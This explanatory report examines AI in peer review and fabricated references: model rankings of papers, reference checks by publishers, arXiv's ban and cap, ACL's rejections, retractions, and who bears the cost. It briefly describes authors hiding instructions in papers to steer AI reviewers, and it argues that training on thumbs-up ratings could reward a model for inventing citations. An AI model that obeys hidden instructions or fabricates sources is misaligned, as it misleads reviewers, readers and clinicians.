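The models are better at ranking papers than at choosing a cutoff for acceptance. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, but the shares they would have accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Opus 5.5's ranking of 99 papers also correlated better with the average of two human reviewers (0.44) than a third human's did (0.23). The true difference between these correlations could be close to zero, and agreement with other reviewers does not prove that a judgment is right. Guo preregistered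 further tests that will compare the models' rankings with ICLR's decisions on 16 December 2026.

Guo therefore recommends using models to raise possible problems and rank papers, and leaving people to decide how much each problem matters. In one award-winning ICML paper, all four main models noticed the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section, yet they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2.

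Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. Guo cites several studies in which instructions hidden in a paper steered the review. ICML exploited the same weakness to catch reviewers. If a conference relied on AI scores, authors would have a strong reason to hide such instructions in their papers.

### Confidentiality and consent

A reviewer who uploads a manuscript to a chatbot may be giving unpublished work to a company without the authors' permission. NeurIPS cites confidentiality as one reason for banning all AI from reviewing in its 2026 track on evaluations and datasets. Its other reason is that researchers are still working out how to use these tools well.

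The usual reply is that reviewers can keep a manuscript private by running a model on their own computer or using a service that does not train on their data. ICML's permissive policy required such a service, but its chairs admitted that they could not realistically enforce this. A conference can avoid this problem by running the model itself. In the NeurIPS main-track experiment, reviewers work on some papers without assistance and on others with a model inside the reviewing system, with either little guidance or more structured instructions.

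Consent matters even when the data are secure, because some authors do not want a machine to process their work at all. Conferences can ask them, as ICML did, and authors allowed limited AI use for 70.6% of its main-track papers. Secrecy is often limited in machine learning anyway. Guo found public preprints with matching titles for 29% of the ICLR submissions he looked up.

### Who answers for the review

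Peer review assumes that a qualified person has considered the paper and can defend the verdict. The essay *AI's latest casualty* argues that the 51 people who used AI in more than half of their ICML reviews had probably let AI do the thinking as well. Authors who receive such a review cannot tell whether an expert agrees with it.

Conferences say that reviewers remain responsible for every sentence they submit. Most reviewers who use AI seem to accept this. In the ICML survey, 83.7% of them said they had checked the model's output very or extremely carefully, and 82.6% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. Reviewers may overstate their own diligence, and even so, about one in six would not vouch for every substantive claim. One respondent did not feel that the review was completely their own, and another said the model might have changed their final judgment.

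Reviewers can also be held responsible only if someone notices a bad review. Authors usually do not know who their reviewers are, so this falls to area chairs. In the survey, 46.9% of area chairs had used AI in their own work, and nearly half of those who described how said they had used it to combine different reviewers' views. Some may therefore have used AI to summarise reviews that were themselves written by AI.

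### Whether reviewers still find different problems

Journals and conferences ask several people to review a paper because each may notice something the others miss. If the reviewers all consult similar models, they may raise the same points. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a language model to list the problems raised in each review and identify those that two reviews of the same paper shared. It defined overlap as the number of shared problems divided by the number in the review that raised fewer. If one review raises six problems, another raises eight and they share one, the overlap is one in six, or 17%.

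At ICLR, the average overlap between two reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews became public in November 2026. A third review raised an average of 5.46 problems that the first two had not, down from 6.12. Within the same paper, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones.

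Similar wording could make criticisms look alike even when their substance differs. Gusev tested this by having a model rewrite pre-2023 human reviews from outlines of their points, which raised the overlap by only 0.9 points. AI use does not clearly explain the whole increase, because overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have taken ideas from a chatbot and written the text themselves.

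Some overlap is useful, since two experts who independently find the same serious flaw are more convincing than one. But an area chair may mistake repeated output from one model for independent agreement. The newest ICLR reviews suggest that AI reviewers also share a habit of criticizing the appendix. Gusev cites a study in which AI reviewers drew more than half of their criticisms from it. In sampled ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms drawn from the appendix rose from 11.3% to 27.6% in a year.

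Supporters of AI reviewing can answer that a labelled AI review need not replace a human reviewer. The AAAI conference gave every main-track submission in 2026 an AI review alongside the human ones. Emi suggests that such a review could also show whether the human reviewers added anything beyond the obvious points. In the ICML survey, 53.9% of respondents supported some form of pilot, though more of them wanted authors to opt in than wanted it for every paper. Human reviewers would stay most independent if they wrote their own reviews before seeing the official AI one.

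### Workload

The strongest practical argument for using AI in peer review is that there are too many papers. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. AAAI received nearly 29,000 for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, points out that early-career researchers do much of this work and that almost nobody is paid for it. Of the ICML reviewers who used AI, 76.3% said it saved them time.

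Some of the time that reviewers save by using AI may become extra work for other people. Authors have to answer every point in a long review, including the trivial and mistaken ones. Emi mentions a reviewer who asked 40 AI-generated questions. Somebody also has to check whether an AI review is right, and Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that doing this properly takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. One ICML area chair thought that checking a model's work took about as long as doing the job without it.

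Conferences can also reduce the reviewing load or share it more fairly. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes penalties for authors who split one project into many similar papers. Authors with four or more submissions must help with reviewing or organisation, and the best quarter of reviewers attend free.

AI can also help reviewers without judging the paper. In a randomised study at ICLR 2025, a model commented on reviewers' drafts, and 27% of those who received its feedback revised their reviews. Evaluators who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. The revised reviews were also longer, so this use of AI may not save time.

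## What publishers, conferences and preprint servers check and how they respond

Journals and conferences increasingly check references with software, and in 2026 some venues introduced severe penalties. The language processing conference ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, and arXiv announced one-year bans. Yet most papers known to contain fabricated references are still online without a correction. When journals do act, one may issue a correction and another a retraction for the same fault.

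### A screening system that publishers share

STM, a trade association of scholarly publishers, runs the STM Integrity Hub, an online service that publishers use to check submitted manuscripts for signs of fraud, especially by paper mills. STM admits its own members automatically and other publishers after a review. Each publisher pays a fee based on the number of manuscripts it receives.

Some checks run automatically across the whole system, and staff can request others for a particular manuscript. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026) lists what publishers screen at submission: email addresses, author identifiers, metadata, references, text and images. STM's Integrity Hub can also detect a manuscript sent to two publishers at once, which neither publisher could discover alone. Kim Eggleton, who heads research integrity at IOP Publishing, says work that used to take hours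 takes moments with the Hub's tools.

Publishers choose which outside tools to switch on, so a manuscript can pass through the Hub without having its references checked. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024) describes a reference check that looks for works listed in Retraction Watch's database of retracted papers. That check cannot detect fabricated references, but by 2026 the Hub could flag those too.

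STM (2025) put the Hub's volume at 125,000 papers a month from more than 35 publishers, with 15 tools. STM (2026) put it at 200,000 papers a month from more than 50 publishers, with 20 tools. Both report that the Hub intercepted about 1,000 submissions a month for suspected paper mill activity, which is 0.8% of the 2025 volume and 0.5% of the 2026 volume. The decrease may not be real, because the 2026 fact sheet still dates its data to September 2025 and STM may not have updated the interception count. The count also covers only suspected paper mills, so it doesn't show how many manuscripts publishers stop because of fabricated references.

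COPE has advised since 2021 that an editor must take part in any decision that directly leads to a paper's acceptance or rejection, so a flag from an AI tool should not be enough to reject a paper. Reviewing flagged papers takes staff, and some publishers' integrity teams have grown from a few people to more than 100.

### What publishers disclose about their own checks

Five large publishers told *Nature* that they check references but gave only general answers, and other journals have done the same. 知识分子's *谁的锅？* (2026), a Chinese report on retractions over fabricated references, repeats the journals' answers from the health news site STAT. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals said they used automated tools and had not found a fabricated reference in any paper they had published. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said they had tools for verifying references. PLOS was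 still looking for a way to build such a tool into its work.

These answers leave out how many manuscripts the tools flag and how many fabricated references they miss. The *Science* journals' clean record could mean that their checks work well or that they miss the same references twice. Springer Nature has retracted a machine-learning book in which it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article in which 12 of 14 references reportedly did not exist, as Tay notes. Looking up three or four entries from either list would probably have revealed the problem.

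Checks can also differ within one publisher. IEEE, the engineering society, screens manuscripts at its journal *IEEE Access*, but local organisers handle peer review for many of its conferences. It publishes about 300,000 conference papers a year. 科学网's *数百条通过广告购买的论文最终刊发* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study by Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin and her colleagues. They collected 4,407 paper titles from advertisements selling places on the author list, and found 2,062 of them in IEEE's conference proceedings. IEEE had retracted 66 of those papers. In total, it retracted 1,700 conference papers in 2025 and another 1,200 in 2026 up to August. It is considering wider use of screening software on conference submissions.

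### Two AI-written papers at *IEEE Access*

*記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026) describes a rare public test of a journal's checks. Benjamin Skuse, a journalist at *IEEE Spectrum*, arranged to send two AI-written papers to Jenny Mahoney, the executive editor of *IEEE Access*, who rejected both before peer review.

For the first, Skuse used the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to write up a study that nobody had done on optical solitons, pulses of light that keep their shape as they travel. He generated the paper one section at a time, and when one chatbot refused a request, he tried the other. According to HeadTopics' *AI生成論文のIEEE Access投稿失敗と科学プロセスの変革*, this took more than 20 prompts.

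The Integrity Hub flagged 12 of the references as fabricated. A second tool, from the company MolecularConnections, could not verify 24. Gemini itself reported seven invented references when Skuse asked it to check the paper. The counts differ partly because a reference that a tool cannot verify may still be real, but any of the three counts would justify a closer look. Gaetano Assanto, a soliton researcher at Roma Tre University, thought the paper looked professional, but he objected to the number of abbreviations in the abstract and doubted some of the physics.

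Skuse produced the second paper with FARS, a system from the company Analemma. Its four AI agents come up with an idea, plan the research, run experiments on a computer and write the paper. FARS wrote a research proposal in 21 minutes and finished the paper within a day. Skuse then deleted the notice that an automated system had done the work and put his own name on the paper.

This time the tools found no fabricated references. Mahoney said the journal would reject the paper because it relied heavily on preprints. She also saw meaningless labels and other oddities in the figures, which the software had not flagged.

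Mahoney knew about the test in advance, so it does not show whether she would normally have noticed those labels. The second paper is more worrying because the reference check had no faults to find. Citing many preprints is also a poor sign of AI authorship, because the paper was about using language models to study solitons, and an honest author would have cited many too. *IEEE Access* requires authors to name any AI system that generated content and to identify the sections containing it. If an author leaves this out, as Skuse did on purpose, an editor has to rely on visible faults, and better AI systems will produce fewer of them.

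### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation", as quoted by 404 Media. His examples were hallucinated references and chatbot remarks left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers. He justified the ban by saying that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". After the ban, the authors may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted.

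A moderator has to document the problem and the section chair has to confirm it, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. Authors can appeal.

The terms sounded milder by July, when Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can ask for reinstatement after the suspension. He said arXiv will require peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the ban. This restriction typically ends after three such papers. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and readers' complaints. Sigurðsson describes the ban as enforcing existing arXiv standards.

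arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. If someone adds a researcher's name without permission, arXiv treats that as serious misconduct and would generally refer it to the institutions concerned. It would not suspend thousands of physicists because one member of their collaboration posted a bad paper, but would leave the main penalty to the collaboration.

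A leftover chatbot remark easily meets the standard of incontrovertible evidence. It is harder to prove that a fabricated reference came from unchecked AI output, which is what the rule concerns, because an author can copy one from another paper without using a chatbot. A copied reference still shows that the author did not look up the work.

The main objections are that the ban is too harsh for a first offence and that arXiv cannot enforce it consistently. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Abalkina welcomes the ban and says it is aimed mainly at paper mills rather than legitimate authors. However, the published terms do not limit the ban to paper mills. Most affected papers in the large audits also have only one or two fabricated references, which looks more like carelessness than mass production.

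Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, supports the aim but doubts that arXiv can judge so many cases and answer the appeals. He argues that if arXiv punishes only a few offenders, the others have little reason to change. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, which supports his doubt about its capacity. If 2% of them had a fabricated reference, moderators would have about 800 cases to document in that month alone. Most fabricated references already get past the moderators.

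### The cap on submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv also limited how many papers each person can submit. Boboris (2026) calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation (*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and those in September led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who far exceeded it.

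Each author may now submit at most two papers per calendar month. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that rejected papers count towards the limit, because moderators have already spent time on them, but papers that authors withdraw before publication do not. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. A separate limit of three manuscripts under consideration at once has applied since 2024.

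The cap restricts careful authors as much as careless ones and is not a penalty. Dietterich defends it by arguing that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. The cap should reduce submissions from those authors, although a group of five can still submit ten papers a month by taking turns uploading them.

### ACL rejects papers it had accepted

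ACL went further than any other conference in this account. Reviewers for its 2026 conference spotted many non-existent references, and the chairs desk-rejected the submissions that contained them. The chairs then checked the final versions of the accepted papers and found non-existent references in more than 100. They rejected these papers too, although some authors had already made travel plans.

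ACL's four program chairs defended the decision in a public statement. They regard a citation as a formal claim about how two works are related, so inventing one compromises the whole document. False references also spread when other authors repeat them and databases list them. The chairs consider it irrelevant whether a person or a language model invented the work, because authors are responsible for checking that it exists.

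The chairs used software to find possible cases, and they and the senior area chairs then confirmed each one. The chairs do not name the software, but any of the five tools that Badalova and Mayr tested would have implicated many innocent authors without that confirmation. David Jurgens, one of the four chairs, developed one of these tools, HalRef, which wrongly flagged most of the sound references in the test.

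One objection is that reviewers had judged these papers worth publishing and the false references may not have affected the results. Some authors may have copied a false reference from Google Scholar, which is why Sakai and colleagues opposed penalties based on a false reference alone. The papers were not yet published, so the chairs could have asked for corrected reference lists. But authors who expect to correct references without penalty after acceptance have little reason to check them beforehand. Fortune notes that under long-standing academic norms, even one fabricated citation would in principle justify rejection.

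ACL's executive later decided that the authors could resubmit their work, but only through the normal process.

Other conferences have adopted similar rules. ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and desk-rejects papers that contain them. EMNLP uses GPTZero software to check every reference in every 2026 submission, and senior committee members verify the flags. It may desk-reject a paper with any unverifiable reference and bar all the paper's authors from submitting to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027.

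EMNLP's wording is riskier than ACL's. ACL acted when its experts had concluded that cited works did not exist, whereas EMNLP's "unverifiable" could include a real report that is hard to find online. Excluding authors for two years for citing such a report would be a serious mistake, so the committee should let them supply a copy before it decides.

### Three retractions

*PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain on 29 September 2025 and retracted it on 6 July 2026 after the editors noticed references they could not verify. Most of the dozen or so references were not in public databases. The two authors, from Ariel University and Tel Aviv University, admitted that they had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs into formatted references and had submitted the result without checking it.

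An ordinary reference manager could have prevented this error by copying the details from PubMed. The authors had probably chosen real papers, but the references no longer identified them after the conversion. They had also used AI to generate a figure, which the journal's rules forbid, so it is unclear whether *PNAS* would have retracted the commentary for its references alone.

"Forty Years of Fertility Transition in Hong Kong" appeared in a Springer Nature journal, *China Population and Development Studies*, in October 2025. The journal retracted it on 15 December because some of its references were AI-generated and did not exist. The first author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong. The corresponding author, a professor there, requested the retraction and resigned as associate dean. The university said it would deal with the student under its disciplinary procedures.

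In September 2025 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article arguing that biased algorithms worsen inequality in health care, and it retracted the article on 28 May 2026. The only author, an American high-school student, had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not checked them. The journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review, but declined to give details.

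The retractions came about nine, two and eight months after publication. These periods include the time before anyone noticed a problem, so they do not measure how quickly each journal investigated. The fastest retraction was the one an author requested.

### How severe a penalty should be

Howard Bauchner of Boston University, commenting on the *Lancet* audit, argued that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference and treat the fabrication as misconduct. Topaz and his colleagues propose a milder policy, in which publishers check references automatically before peer review and promptly correct or retract a paper if fabricated references affect its conclusions. They also want research integrity databases to record fabricated references as a separate category.

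Journals have rarely acted on fabricated references in published papers. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that few of the papers flagged in the *Lancet* audit were corrected or retracted, and none for the fabricated references. The corrections left those references in place. In science and engineering, journals had retracted only two of the 619 affected papers.

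Outcomes have varied when journals and authors have acted. Korea JoongAng Daily describes two Korean cases that ended quite differently from the case of the dentistry article that misquoted Cabanac's preprint.

| Paper | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dentistry article | A garbled reference that a co-author blamed on a language model | Correction |
| Korean paper on an AI agent posing as a biotechnology specialist | 11 invented references | The authors withdrew it |
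| Korean study of China's space industry | Errors in 17 of about 40 references | Retraction and a three-year publication ban for the researcher |
| *PNAS* commentary | Most references invented, AI-generated figure | Retraction |
| *Journal of Medical Ethics* article | Invented references, evidence of manipulated peer review | Retraction |

Bauchner's rule would be simple to apply, but it would often warn readers off results that are still sound. The *Lancet* audit found fabricated references in 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews. If a trial's introduction cites a non-existent study, the trial's patients and measurements are still real, and doctors may need the result. A systematic review's conclusions, however, depend on the studies it cites. If a review counts a non-existent study as evidence, its authors have to redo the analysis, and the journal should retract the review if the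 answer changes.

The number of fabricated references is a useful warning but a poor basis for a penalty. Five or more suggest that nobody read the reference list, and an editor should examine the rest of the paper closely. But the fabricated references in the *PNAS* paper probably all came from a single formatting request, while one invented study may be the only support for another paper's central claim.

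A better test is to ask the authors which works they meant. If a chatbot garbled real references, they can usually name the originals, as happened with the NeurIPS paper that had the "Mineclip" entry. If they asked a chatbot for a source to fit a sentence, they have no original to name and must find other evidence for the sentence or remove it. The test also helps when researchers caught with fabricated references say they failed to check what a tool had given them, a common excuse that is usually plausible and easy to make.

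Carelessness and fraud can produce identical reference lists, so editors need other evidence to establish fraud, such as manipulated peer review or an advertisement selling places on the author list. ACL's chairs consider inventing a citation and letting a program invent one equally unacceptable. That is right for readers, who are misled either way, but it is less convincing as a guide to punishing authors, because a person who invents a study knows that it is false. Caroline Sutton, STM's chief executive, also wants a clearer distinction between honest mistakes and manipulation, partly so that researchers feel less shame about retracting a flawed paper.

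Talking to authors can show whether they understand their own paper. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) describes an experiment at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, chose ten papers that were due for desk rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. One paper's authors withdrew it, one author was too busy, and one did not turn up. Shah discussed the other seven papers with their authors. For three of these papers, the authors could not answer basic questions about the problem they had studied, their notation or where the paper supported a claim in its abstract. The journal rejected all ten papers. Shah had picked doubtful papers, so the result is weak evidence about authors in general, and no large conference could interview everyone. But an editor could interview authors before imposing a ban.

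Co-authors are a harder problem because EMNLP's exclusion can cover every author of a paper, including a statistician who never saw the reference list. Shared liability gives each author a reason to check the references. But rejecting the joint paper may be incentive enough, and banning unrelated work seems excessive for somebody who only trusted a colleague.

The harshest automatic penalties apply to papers that few people have read. An EMNLP submission with one unverifiable reference could get its authors banned from submitting for two years, while hundreds of published medical papers with three or more fabricated references have not even been corrected. Journals could correct every confirmed case and retract only papers whose conclusions no longer have support. Bans would make more sense for repeat offenders and for authors who cannot explain their own work. This approach would end few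 careers, but far more authors would have to answer for their references than do now.

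## Who bears the cost of a fabricated reference

Journals and conferences hold authors responsible for fabricated references, but much of the burden falls on people who did not write the paper. Suppose, in the invented nursing example, an author writes that night shifts cause medication errors and asks a chatbot for a source. The chatbot supplies Marsh and Okafor's "Night shifts and medication errors: a randomised trial", which does not exist, and the author saves an hour of searching.

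### The author and the reviewers

Even a careful author can miss a fabricated reference. Topaz's writing app inserted one into a commentary he was polishing. He told the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* that he had gone through all his references because he knew that language models invent them, but he still missed this one. He told CBS News that he was mortified. An author faces no consequences if nobody notices the false reference.

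Most reviewers lose no time to a fabricated reference either, because they don't look references up. Reviewers who check spend longer on a fabricated reference than on a real one, because a single failed search doesn't prove that the reference is fake.

### The librarian

A psychologist at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England wanted to read two works cited in an article on mental health after bowel diversion surgery. The article had appeared in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal. According to Retraction Watch, the psychologist could not find either work and asked Jessica Waite, a librarian at the hospital, for help. Waite opened the journal issues named in the references and found different articles there. She then searched for the rest of the references and found that 12 of the 14 did not exist.

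The article's author said she had submitted the wrong draft. By her account, AI tools had added false references as she revised, and she had kept some to verify later in case they were real. She sent Retraction Watch a new list of 21 references, but the site could verify only four. She then sent another list of 25, which all appeared to be real. She also said the article's claims had not changed, so somebody has to check whether the 25 new sources support claims she first published with almost no real sources.

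Waite said that fake references made her job "so much harder", both when she searches the literature for clinicians and when she teaches others to do it. Rolling Stone Italia's *Aspetta, in che senso l'AI rischia di "distruggere la conoscenza"?* cites some estimates that university librarians spend up to 15% of their working time on requests for works that chatbots invented. Since that is the upper figure, a typical library probably loses much less.

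### The scholar who never wrote the paper

On 31 March 2026, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, to apologise for an article that had falsely cited her and five other scholars, and to tell her about its retraction. In Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), Richardson praises the editor for informing everyone the false references could have harmed. She suspects that most such references are never discovered.

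She is probably right, since publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit. Scholars seldom have a way to find out. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, learned that a paper in a Springer Nature journal had credited him with a work that does not exist, but he investigates faulty papers for a living. Retraction Watch also describes an editorial by a higher education journal's editors, in which at least nine of the 31 references were to non-existent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they had not written.

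These cases show that scholars receive false credit, but not that it has damaged anyone's career, though some harm is likely. In the nursing example, Marsh and Okafor now appear to have run a randomised trial, and colleagues may ask them for its data or criticise them for its result. A researcher who did study medication errors may lose a citation, often to somebody better known, because chatbots tend to credit prominent scholars.

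### How an invented work gets a record

Tay explains how Google Scholar can create an entry for a work it has found only in reference lists. It tries to match each reference in the scholarly documents it collects to a document in its index, and counts the matches as citations. When a reference matches nothing, Google Scholar may build an entry from the reference alone, probably once several papers have cited the work. The entry has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it still has a citation count.

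Such entries are useful for real works that are not online. Tay's blog posts have them because scholars have cited the posts. But an entry for a book that exists only in print looks just like an entry for a work that does not exist.

The non-existent work attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva that Tay investigated had 43 citations. Anyone who searched for its title would find two real researchers, a subject they have published on and other papers that seem to have used the work. Andrew Heiss, who teaches public policy at Georgia State University, had the same problem while marking essays. When he looked up a false source on Google Scholar, he found dozens of published papers citing slight variations of it, according to Rolling Stone Italia. Some students had found false references in real papers and could not understand why they lost marks for using them.

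Fabricated references also spread to reference managers and library search systems. Some publishers' websites have a link beside each reference that opens a page in the reader's library catalogue. The software fills in that page from the reference, so an invented work gets what looks like a catalogue record, with the option of ordering a copy from another library. If a reader orders a copy, a librarian has to look for it.

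Chatbots with web search usually can't read Google Scholar, which blocks automated visitors, but they can read the web pages of papers that cite the invented work. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the Williamson and Piattoeva reference. It said the work existed and pointed to a journal's web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference as false, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. Newer models may assess such pages more carefully, but they will still encounter them.

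OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create entries for references they cannot match, so a chatbot that searches only these databases is less likely to be misled. But if their matching is too loose, they may link a false reference to a real article with a similar title and add one to that article's citation count.

### Whether later models learn the reference

It is much less certain that language models learn fabricated references from the papers they train on. Zhao and colleagues warn of a feedback loop, because developers often train models on the open-access papers that contain these references. Topaz told *National Business Daily* that such a loop was his greatest worry. Neither team tested whether it happens. Tay doubts that faulty references from before ChatGPT had much influence, since they make up a tiny fraction of the training text. He knows of no study that has checked,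 and suggests taking false references known from those years and testing whether models produce them unusually often.

Tay's doubt seems justified for a reference that appears in only one paper. Models reproduce real references reliably only when many papers have cited them, and the same should be true of false ones. Models are more likely to learn a false reference with 43 citations, but few false references have that many.

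The closest thing to a test began in 2024, when Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, posted two blog entries and two preprints about "bixonimania", an invented disease in which blue light supposedly darkens the skin around the eyes. The preprints listed a lead author at a nonexistent university and thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy. According to AI Central's *Bixonimania*, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity were presenting the disease as real within months. The journal *Cureus* published a paper that cited one of the preprints, and retracted that paper only after *Nature* contacted the journal.

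AI Central concludes that the preprints had entered the models' training data. That is possible, but some of these chatbots search the web and may have found the preprints there. The models also had whole documents about bixonimania to draw on, whereas a fabricated reference is a single line in a list.

### From a systematic review to a patient

Clinical guidelines advise doctors on how to treat a condition. They rely heavily on systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question and often combine their results. The invented nursing trial would affect a patient only if a review counted it as evidence, a guideline panel changed its advice as a result, and a hospital followed that advice.

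The first step should be difficult, because reviewers combining results have to extract the number of participants and the outcomes from each study, and a nonexistent study has no text to extract them from. A false reference can more easily enter the introduction or discussion of a systematic review, where it affects no calculation. The 79 systematic reviews with fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit may include both kinds. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, complained to Retraction Watch that Topaz's team had not separated references that a paper's conclusions depend on from less important ones.

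The audit's figures also do not show that review authors are more careless than other authors. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references per paper, but, as Topaz acknowledges, they have longer reference lists. If they cite 57% more works than other papers, the rate per reference is the same.

In a statement from Columbia Nursing, Topaz said that other papers already cited some of the 18 fake references among the surgical paper's 30, and that these also appeared in systematic reviews. In May 2026 he told MedPage Today that follow-up work was finding fabricated references in clinical guidelines too, according to Awesome Capital's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2026), a blog repost of the report. He gave no figures. The university's press release of 27 October, carried by Business News This Week, describes four of the team's studies from this year, none of them about guidelines.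 So the evidence for fabricated references in guidelines is still mainly Topaz's remark.

Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one co-author from the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a suspected paper mill. Clinical guidelines, policy documents and patents frequently cite these papers. A guideline author who looks one up will find it, because the papers exist, but would discover a fabricated reference at once.

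None of this shows that a patient was harmed. Topaz told *National Business Daily* that his team had not tracked patients' outcomes and would not claim to have measured medical harm. His warning on CBS News that doctors could be choosing treatments based on studies that never existed describes a risk. His statement for Columbia Nursing that the discovery "directly impacts patients" goes further than his evidence.

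References that seem not to exist have also appeared in government decisions. The US Department of Health and Human Services cited public health studies when it restricted funding for teenage pregnancy prevention to programmes that teach abstinence. The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* reports that a federal judge found some of the studies appeared not to exist or not to support the department's claims. The judge suspended the order, which had already led to millions of dollars in grant cuts. The programmes that lost grants bore that cost, but the false references may not have caused it, because officials could have decided first and looked for sources afterwards.

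### How much harm one reference does

The harm depends mainly on what the reference is for. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) points out that most references give credit, supply background or justify a method, whereas in a review article the cited works are the data. Suppose a review of 100 articles reports that five of them mention a side effect of a drug. If those five articles do not exist, the review has no evidence for the side effect.

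A single fabricated reference on a peripheral point does little harm, because the paper's results don't depend on it. A few readers waste time looking for the cited work, and others go on believing it exists.

Miscitations probably mislead readers far more often than fabricated references do. Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis which found that almost 17% of the claims that medical publications attribute to a source were inaccurate. Roughly half of these inaccuracies were major, for example because the source did not support the claim at all. Major inaccuracies therefore affected about 8% of claims, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references on PubMed Central were hallucinated in 2025. The first figure is a share of claims and the second is a share of references, but that difference cannot explain such a large gap.

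Even small losses of time add up. If each of the roughly 147,000 hallucinated references estimated for 2025 wasted a total of half an hour of readers' time, the loss would be 73,500 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. The half hour is a guess, and many fabricated references will waste no time because nobody looks for them.

### Why a thumbs-up records none of this

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each answer so that users can tell the developer whether they liked it. The author in the nursing example would probably press thumbs-up, if either, because the answer came within seconds and fitted the sentence. People usually rate an answer within minutes, before they have looked anything up. Even Topaz, who did check his references, would have had no reason to complain about his app that day.

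The problem is discovered much later, if at all, because a reader can ask a librarian for the cited work only after the paper is published, usually months after submission. An author who hears from the journal could in principle return to the old conversation and press thumbs-down, but will have more urgent things to do.

Waite and Richardson had no conversation to rate because neither of them used the chatbot, and a person in their position usually can't tell which chatbot produced the reference. They can complain to the journal, which may correct the paper, but the journal has no routine way to tell the chatbot's developer. If the author used a writing app built on another company's model, even the author's own rating may reach only the app's maker.

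A hypothetical example shows how misleading the ratings could be. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers with references, and 10,000 of them contain a fabricated one. If a tenth of the users who receive these answers check the references straight away, and 5% of those who check press thumbs-down, the developer gets 50 negative ratings. If 2% of the other 9,000 users press thumbs-up, the same answers get 180 positive ratings.

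Ratings might even encourage fabrication. If a chatbot responds that it has no trial on medication errors to cite, the author is left without a source, and some authors will rate that answer poorly. A developer who trains a model to earn better ratings could then teach it to invent the trial.

There seem to be no public data comparing users' ratings with references that later proved false, so this account of the ratings is inferred from how the buttons work. Some users check every reference before rating, and their complaints are accurate, but there are probably too few of these users to reveal a change in how often a chatbot fabricates references. If a new version of the chatbot in the example fabricated references twice as often, the developer would receive 50 more complaints per million answers, along with 180 more thumbs-up for answers citing works that do not exist.

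## Whether integrity checks could warn a chatbot developer that a model has got worse

A developer is unlikely to learn from users' ratings that its chatbot has started to invent more references, because the people who discover the problem are rarely the ones who used the chatbot. Publishers are better placed to notice, since many of them now look up references in submitted manuscripts. A jump in flags after a company released a new model might show that the model does worse than its predecessor. Editors use these checks to decide about manuscripts, and it is unclear whether any publisher also sends the results privately to AI developers.

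Integrity checks would be a poor way to warn a developer that a model has got worse. Their flags would arrive late, rarely identify a model, and become more common whenever more authors use chatbots. Individual confirmed cases could still be useful, because a developer can turn them into test questions to compare the old and new versions.

### What developers already measure

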